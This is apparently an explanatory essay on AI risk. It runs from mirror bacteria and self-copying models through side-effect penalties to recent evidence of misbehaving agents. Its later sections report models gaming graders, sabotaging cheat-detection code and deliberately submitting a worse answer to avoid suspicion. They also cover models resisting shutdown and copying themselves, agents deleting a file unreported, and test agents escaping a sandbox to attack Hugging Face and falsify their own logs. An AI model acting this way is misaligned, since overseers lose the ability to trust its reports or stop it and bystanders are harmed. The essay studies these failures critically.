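The closest thing to grey goo that scientists worry about today is a mirror bacterium. Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a December 2024 article in *Science* by Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, warned against making one. Adamala had previously worked towards creating mirror cells.

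Immune systems often recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and might miss a mirror-image microbe. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail to control mirror bacteria. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody create one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Researchers still disagree about how early work toward a mirror cell should stop.

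Like grey goo, mirror bacteria would copy themselves in the open and feed on what they found there. They are much more plausible than goo, because ordinary bacteria already show that the machinery works. They could feed on fewer things, though, because many nutrients are themselves left-handed or right-handed. They would also kill by infection rather than by turning the biosphere into copies of themselves, so Freitas's satellites would detect no unusual heat.

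Phoenix and Drexler's argument about incentives partly applies here. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a mirror cell. The *Science* article did not call for an end to that work. But a mirror cell that made such drugs cheaply would have some commercial value, which grey goo never had.

### AI models that copy themselves

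Copying software doesn't require assembling atoms, but a large AI model needs a powerful computer to run on. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had set up separate working copies of themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. Britain's AI Security Institute ran harder tests in 2025, which included obtaining computers and money. The best model reached a success rate above 50 per cent in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each task. It had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. By December 2025 the institute was reporting that success rates in its copying tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent.

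Those models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which could probably do at least as well. The tests measure whether a model can make a copy when a tester asks it to. They don't show whether a model would do so unasked, or whether the copies could keep multiplying while people tried to shut them down.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes its central warning, a "worry" that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei thought the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Joy had been far less worried about networks in 2000, writing that runaway copying there could at worst disable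 a machine or take down a service.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security specialists were divided. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, and would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought that taking over the entire internet was nearly impossible, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched". These positions are more compatible than they sound, since a swarm could do enormous damage without controlling everything. Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is still unresolved.

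Amodei extrapolated the swarm from an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. By the published accounts, those agents were alarming because they found a way to work together. They had not multiplied from a single escaped copy, which is an important difference from grey goo. Agents can also plan new tactics when defenders respond, which neither Drexler's replicators nor bacteria could do.

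An AI swarm's need for supplies is a more familiar limit. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. Companies that sell access to their models can monitor the swarm and cut it off. Attackers can avoid that by using openly available models, but they still have to pay for computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

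The agents would be less constrained if they stole their computing power. But most of the devices that botnets hijack, such as home routers and cameras, are far too weak to run a capable model. The agents would have to take over servers in data centres and keep control of them while the owners investigated the unusual load.

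## How were the scenarios turned into problems that can be tested?

Ten years before he warned of AI swarms, Dario Amodei was a researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. In June 2016, he and five others from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of safety problems that people could study with existing machine-learning systems. They knew the literature on superintelligence and cited Bostrom's book, but thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise.

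"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident broadly, as a case where designers have a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system they build and deploy for it produces harmful results they did not expect. A paperclip maximiser destroying the Earth would be an accident in this sense, and so would a cleaning robot breaking a vase.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the designers went wrong. The designers may write down the wrong objective, so that even a system that learns it perfectly does harm. They may know the right objective but lack the resources to check often whether the system is meeting it. Or the objective may be right but the system may learn it badly, because it had too little data or because the data didn't resemble the conditions it ended up working in. Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary office-cleaning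 robot to illustrate all five problems on their list.

Two of them come from a wrong objective. A *negative side effect* is damage to something the objective doesn't mention, as when the robot knocks over a vase because it is in the way of the quickest route. *Reward hacking* is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it can disable its vision. If they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can make new ones. Because cleaning well takes a lot of bleach, they might reward the robot for using bleach, and it may then pour the bleach down the drain.

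*Scalable oversight* concerns objectives that take too much work to check every time. The designers' real goal might be for users to be happy with the office after inspecting it for several hours. Nobody can do that after every practice run, so the designers use signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. The robot should throw out a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost something.

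The last two problems arise in learning. A robot that learns by trial and error has to try things whose results it can't predict, and *safe exploration* means doing this without disasters. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. A robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash an office dog with soap because it has never encountered a dog before. Such errors are worse when the system is confident, because it then gives people no reason to check.

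Each problem came with suggested experiments. Researchers could fill a simulated room with vases, rearrange them for every run, and see whether an agent learned to avoid them without being told to. To study oversight, they could show an agent its score in only 10 per cent of practice runs and measure how much more slowly it learned.

### What became of the paperclips

The paperclip machine's goal leaves out nearly everything people value, and side effects come from the same fault on a smaller scale. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment gives no value to the rest, so an agent may do great damage there for a tiny gain on its task. The machine that covers the galaxy with smiling faces is an example of reward hacking. Its makers' failure to notice the mistake in time is a problem of scalable oversight, although Amodei and colleagues worried about the resources needed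 for checking, whereas Bostrom had worried about a machine that might become superintelligent within days.

Safe exploration and distributional shift have no counterpart in the story, because the paperclip maximiser is too competent to make mistakes. Both problems came from ordinary machine learning and robotics, where researchers had already studied safe exploration at length.

The danger of a machine with overwhelming power became the smaller problem of a robot that *could* easily do damage. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising a robot for getting into such positions, for example by carrying water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to spill any. They considered measuring a robot's influence by "empowerment", roughly how much an agent's choices determine what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes offers only the choice of pressing it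 or not, so it counts for very little on this measure. A robot penalised for its options might also smash the vase now so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions resistance to shutdown only in a parenthesis, which calls it "an interesting problem in its own right" and refers readers to other people's work. The paper comes closest to the original story when it discusses reward hacking and remarks that an agent could have a reason to coerce or harm a person who hands out its rewards. Amodei and colleagues considered small accidents a very concrete threat and the risk of larger ones harder to gauge, but thought it prudent to prepare for both.

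"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) kept the paperclip argument's account of how goals go wrong, but mostly set aside its account of why nobody could stop the machine. That made the problems testable, but researchers could make a lot of progress on keeping a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase and still not learn whether a machine could ever overpower people.

### Penalising side effects

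Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 0.1 points for every second it takes. If walking through a vase saves two seconds, breaking the vase is worth 0.2 points. The designers can subtract a point for broken vases, but they would have to do the same for scratched walls, shorted sockets and anything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore proposed a general penalty for changing the environment. Later researchers wrote it in roughly this form:

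total reward = task reward − λ × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty counts. The difficulty is in choosing the baseline and in measuring the distance.

An obvious baseline is the room as the robot found it, but the penalty then grows with every change, whoever causes it. If somebody drinks a cup of coffee, the room has changed, so a robot that can stop them will score higher by doing so. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) demonstrated this effect in a tiny simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, while the agent earns points only for reaching a square elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designers want and 0 is taking the customer's food, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Two of the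 three penalties tested with the starting state as the baseline lowered the score to 0.

Amodei and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested a passive baseline, which is the state the room would be in if the robot had stood still. The customer would still eat the sushi, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to interfere. In the restaurant test, every penalty with this baseline did nearly as well as possible.

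Stopping isn't always safe, however. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a car on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. If the penalty measures the agent's driving against that crash, it doesn't discourage lesser damage, such as spilling coffee on the seats.

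The passive baseline can also lead an agent to undo its good work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty almost always left the vase off the belt.

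Krakovna and colleagues avoided this with a moving baseline. At each step they compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then loses points for each change once, when the change is made, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. The comparison must also include later effects, since a vase placed on a belt breaks only some steps later.

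They also changed the distance measure. Under a simple measure, the agent gets the full penalty of 1 if it can no longer get back to the baseline, so after it breaks one vase, breaking the others adds no penalty. Their alternative, relative reachability, is the share of all possible states that the agent could have reached from the baseline and no longer can. For example, three vases that nobody can mend have eight possible arrangements of whole and broken, all reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts four of the eight out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875.

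With the moving baseline, this measure and a related one passed all three main tests. But the test worlds had only a few squares, and the exact calculation compares every possible state with every other, which would be infeasible in a real office.

Lindner and colleagues found further problems. Suppose an agent goes shopping and leaves the front door open, so the wind knocks over a vase. Under the moving baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. Designers want an agent to undo damage like this but not to undo the task itself, and none of the baselines distinguished between the two. A very capable agent might also do nothing, because if it can foresee that walking across a room will slightly alter next month's weather, every action carries a large penalty. To let it walk but not cause a hurricane,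 the designers have to specify which changes matter, which is mostly work that the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

One proposed fix was to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stayed done, so that it would not undo its work. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that this gives the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because the rewards stop when it is off. Krakovna and colleagues had found a similar result in a simulated test with an off switch. With the passive baseline, penalties that counted only lost options led the agent to disable the switch. Penalties that also counted gained options did not, but they discouraged useful changes. In this simulation, an attempt to make an agent cautious thus led it to resist shutdown, as the paperclip machine does.

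The problem of the cleaning robot's stray phone also arises for language models that use software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects this research to such models and trains them on examples of actions they must not take. The paper tested them on tasks with an ambiguous contact, and none of the trained versions had learned to ask.

### The boat that never finished

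In December 2016 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and his colleague Jack Clark described a real example of reward hacking in an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race.

According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

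The agent had learned very well, but the score was a poor measure of winning. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a small reward given along the way to make a long task easier to learn. Shaping rewards change which strategy is best unless designers choose them carefully, and here the best strategy no longer involved racing.

The boat is good evidence for the paperclip argument's claim about goals, because nobody programmed a silly goal and the agent still pursued something its makers didn't want. It isn't evidence about power, since the agent couldn't act outside the game and the researchers could stop it at any time. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. Current models have far more room to act. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) discusses the boat alongside an AI research assistant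 that tried to rewrite the code imposing its time limit.

### Two crashes and a cancer adviser

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the 2016 list with failures outside the laboratory. They concluded that these failures were seldom purely technical, and that the list paid too little attention to the companies and people around the technology.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and was still more than 100 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian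 or correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the human operator, who was looking at a phone. The company had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the collision as the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors that resulted from the company's safety culture. Raji and Dobbe write that the board declared the official cause to be Uber's "inadequate safety culture". This understates the operator's role, but the difference barely weakens their argument, because managers could have reviewed how operators behaved in the cars and rarely did. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019)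 reports that the board's chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

In May 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went under a lorry that was turning across a Florida highway. Neither the system nor the driver reacted to the lorry, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributes the crash to the lorry driver failing to give way and the car's driver relying too heavily on the automation, and finds that Tesla's design allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. The NTSB later found almost the same causes for another fatal Tesla crash, at Delray Beach in Florida.

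Raji and Dobbe observe that the driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time. The paperclip machine resists being switched off, but in this crash the off switch worked and the driver didn't use it. Wiener warned in 1960 that an off switch doesn't help people who don't know when to press it, and his warning fits the crash better than anything in the paperclip story does.

Raji and Dobbe's medical case is IBM's Watson. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a version meant to advise on treatment. Raji and Dobbe say that privacy laws kept patient records from the system, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles and was often too general to help. Dark Daily, a laboratory-industry news site, describes a more technical problem, saying that Watson couldn't extract information from electronic records as the researchers had expected.

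A sister product, Watson for Oncology, gives clearer evidence about data. Morris (2018) reports that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed them to training on hypothetical patients. IBM disputed the account, and no patients came to harm. According to Advisory Board (2018), the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, which had helped to train the system, said the errors arose during testing. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reviews 26 studies in which Watson for Oncology agreed with teams of doctors 23 to 96 per cent of the time. Agreement was generally lower where the recommended treatments were hard to get, as one would expect of advice based on a few specialists at one leading American hospital. However, disagreement alone doesn't show who was right.

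### Layers of the same accident

A defender of the 2016 list could reply that Raji and Dobbe describe other layers of the same accidents. Safety engineers illustrate such layers with the Swiss cheese model, which *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies to AI. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

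The Tempe crash fits this picture well. The software failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle where there was no crossing, which looks like distributional shift. Braking, the operator and the managers were further layers of protection, and any of them might have saved Herzberg. The NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. Watson can also be described in the 2016 terms. Learning whether a patient recovers is slow and expensive, so its makers trained it on substitutes, and Raji and Dobbe themselves discuss it under scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues had also written that solving side effects would not replace extensive testing.

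The reply works less well when the slices affect one another. The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. People stop watching a machine that hardly ever fails, so a better classifier could have made the operator less likely to catch its mistakes. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's own braking available while Uber's software was driving. This fix required no progress on any of the five problems.

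Layers also don't account for harm that a company is willing to accept. Raji and Dobbe's example is Netflix, which ran a contest to improve its recommendations and faced a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' viewing records. They doubt that it would have compromised without the legal threat. Unlike the designers of the cleaning robot, who would save the vase if they knew how, a company that profits from a side effect may know how to prevent it and still allow it. The 2016 definition of an accident doesn't cover such cases because it requires the harm to be unexpected.

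Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to make a point, so the cases can't show how often organisations are to blame and how often objectives are. None of the three involved an agent that had learned to maximise a score, as the boat had. Companies now deploy agents that can do much more than steer a boat. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) similarly divides responsibility for their accidents between the underlying model, which determines how inclined an agent is to misbehave, and the tools people give it, which determine how much damage follows. In the incidents it lists, the agents could send emails, run code and modify databases, and nobody could reverse what they did.

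## Do current AI systems behave as the paperclip argument predicts?

The paperclip argument predicts that an agent will satisfy its goal in ways nobody wanted, gather resources and access, disregard anyone in its way, resist correction, and pursue a single aim steadily. An agent could show some of these behaviours without the others. For example, a model might cheat constantly and still stop whenever somebody told it to. Researchers have now run experiments on all five behaviours, and an accident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved several of them.

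### Gaming the goal

Agents built on language models cheat on a much wider range of tasks than the boat that circled a lagoon in 2016, which could only play one game. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company opened to the public in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The testers ran each variant of a scenario five times.

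OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and its older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models on sale, so its low rate suggests that cheating does not simply grow with intelligence. Developers can apparently suppress much of the tendency, which is consistent with Omohundro's definition of a drive. But a rate of 0.8 per cent would still mean 8,000 cheating runs in every million.

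Models cheat more on hard security tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. When not warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. In many of the other passes, they had looked up a published answer.

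The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so one extra case of cheating would change its rate by more than four percentage points.

The large overall drop in cheating may have occurred because the models had not previously been told that cheating was forbidden. Alternatively, they may have been aiming for a high score all along, and the threat of automatic failure made cheating a worse way to get one.

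### The task or the score?

A model that pursues the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work, behaves the same as a model that pursues its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

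The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

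A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial coding style choices, where later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers.

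This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can shift a model's aim from doing the task to scoring well, but it comes from one family of OpenAI models, in versions the company never sold. The aim also differs from making paperclips because what counts as scoring well can vary. When the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what scored well, its behaviour changed too.

That flexibility helps a developer who controls the grader, but it makes good behaviour in a test harder to trust. In one example selected by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Low cheating rates on a public tracker could partly reflect models recognising tests in the same way. They could also reflect real improvement, and we can't separate the two explanations using the rates alone.

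### Do small cheats lead to worse conduct?

Anthropic researchers tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in real coding environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs.

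The researchers' remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the worse behaviour mostly disappeared. This suggests the model had learned that it was the sort of system that misbehaves and acted accordingly elsewhere, rather than working out that sabotage would help it reach some goal. The paperclip argument predicts harmful conduct from calculation, whereas this looks more like a bad habit spreading. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as only partial.

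One experiment compared gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, with a version trained to cheat on tests. Changing a model's beliefs about its grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

Cheating can also pass from one agent to another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents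 who had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen nothing.

Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, as well as cheats that had worked. An agent that cared only about its score would have copied only the ones that worked, so imitation explains this behaviour better than calculation does. The behaviour is still worrying, because catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading.

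Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers Gray Swan's results and relays the worry stated in the title. The experiments show that small cheats can lead to worse ones, but how often depends on what the model has learned to associate with cheating and on what other agents around it are doing.

### Resources, bystanders and the off switch

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked directly for instrumental goals and compared models such as OpenAI's o1, which developers had trained heavily by reinforcement learning, with models trained mainly on human ratings. In one case, a model told to make money began copying itself. This closely matches Omohundro's prediction, but in an invented scenario a model can write about copying itself without consequences, and stories about machines that do so are common in its training text.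 Evidence from agents with real access is more convincing, and most of it comes from the July accident.

Disregard for bystanders is easier to find in routine work. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. According to Faisal, it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The loss of the file was a harmful side effect of the task, like the vase broken by the cleaning robot.

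*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) says the same evaluation exposed a growing problem of control.

The most direct evidence on whether current systems resist correction comes from shutdown tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple mathematics problems and then warned them that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without instructions about shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with instructions to allow it. In later tests some models interfered up to 97 per cent of the time despite instructions not to, although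 the results depended heavily on the wording.

A model can resist shutdown without any wish to survive because, like Omohundro's chess robot, it can't finish its task once it is switched off. The experiment supports the paperclip argument well on that point. But a single sentence of instruction cut o3's resistance from 79 to 7, which shows that much of it came from unclear priorities. Bostrom's machine would have kept resisting despite the instruction.

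Hiding misconduct is a less overt way to avoid correction. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### One aim or a hot mess?

A machine that ends the world with paperclips has to pursue them consistently for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in that way, by steadily pursuing the wrong thing, or by doing different wrong things each time. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

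error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, and one whose answers vary but are right on average has only variance. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 when all the error is bias to 1 when all of it is variance.

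The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Qwen3 model on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. The researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question, because hard questions need more reasoning and this could have explained the pattern. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

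Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were about as coherent or less so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future systems would sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, and would be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

Incoherence is easy to misread because it measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance. In an invented example, a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its incoherence is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, so its incoherence is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. The larger model is three times as incoherent by this measure, but its total error is a fifth as large and its variance is also lower.

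The tests also measured how far models' answers to set questions were from the correct ones. They can show that a model makes mistakes while working towards an answer, but they reveal little about whether an agent would keep returning to the same aim over several days. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made the errors more coherent, which matters if many agents can share their work. In partial support of the paperclip argument, they also concluded that if models are less likely to pursue an accidental goal steadily, research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

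### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, and meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, the agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

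Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three investigators are staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

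The agents had the narrow goal of passing a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent, and some of these may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. The figure counts tasks, not hours of work, but it shows that the trouble came mostly from tasks the models had never solved. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort.

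About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the attack came from an internal research model, but agents running the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol joined in.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it, not to steal the answers, as early news reports had said. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already produce the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attack as an elaborate cover-up. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, they reasoned about fooling the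 automated scorer, not people.

The expectation was wrong. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent got its flag, so the agents carried on for days without improving their scores.

Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access, credentials and information that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective", in OpenAI's words. Outside laboratory scenarios, this is the closest behaviour yet to Bostrom's prediction about instrumental goals.

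Other details fit the theory less well. An agent that cared only about its own score would protect its own run, but some agents ruined theirs to gather information for the others. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. One hesitated over an unauthorised action, received the message "GO" from another agent, and treated that as permission. OpenAI concluded that the agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents, whereas a paperclip maximiser would guard its own goal.

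Also, not all the agents disregarded bystanders. Some read the board, called the activity unethical and left. Others vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These agents were a minority. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack quickly joined in, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds.

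The damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. They obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Hugging Face's own investigation found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Later in July, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

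People stopped the agents once they knew what was happening, but finding out took a long time, which fits Wiener's warning about machines that act faster than their operators understand. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini notes that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI stopped the tests after an alert on 19 July and traced the attack to its own agents a day later.

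### Other incidents in 2026

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers soon identified similar incidents at companies other than OpenAI, and that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, counts at least three laboratories with such incidents by mid-August.

In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which quotes the report, adds that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. An "episode" can be anything from an odd search for a file to an attack, so the total is a poor measure of harm, but with so many episodes it is hard to treat the July accident as a freak event.

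The best-known count of loss-of-control incidents from outside the AI companies comes from the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that it recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in 2026 by late August. Some users said an AI system had impersonated them, or copied their writing style to give itself consent. Most incidents caused no significant harm, but the researchers found that a growing proportion showed serious signs of deception.

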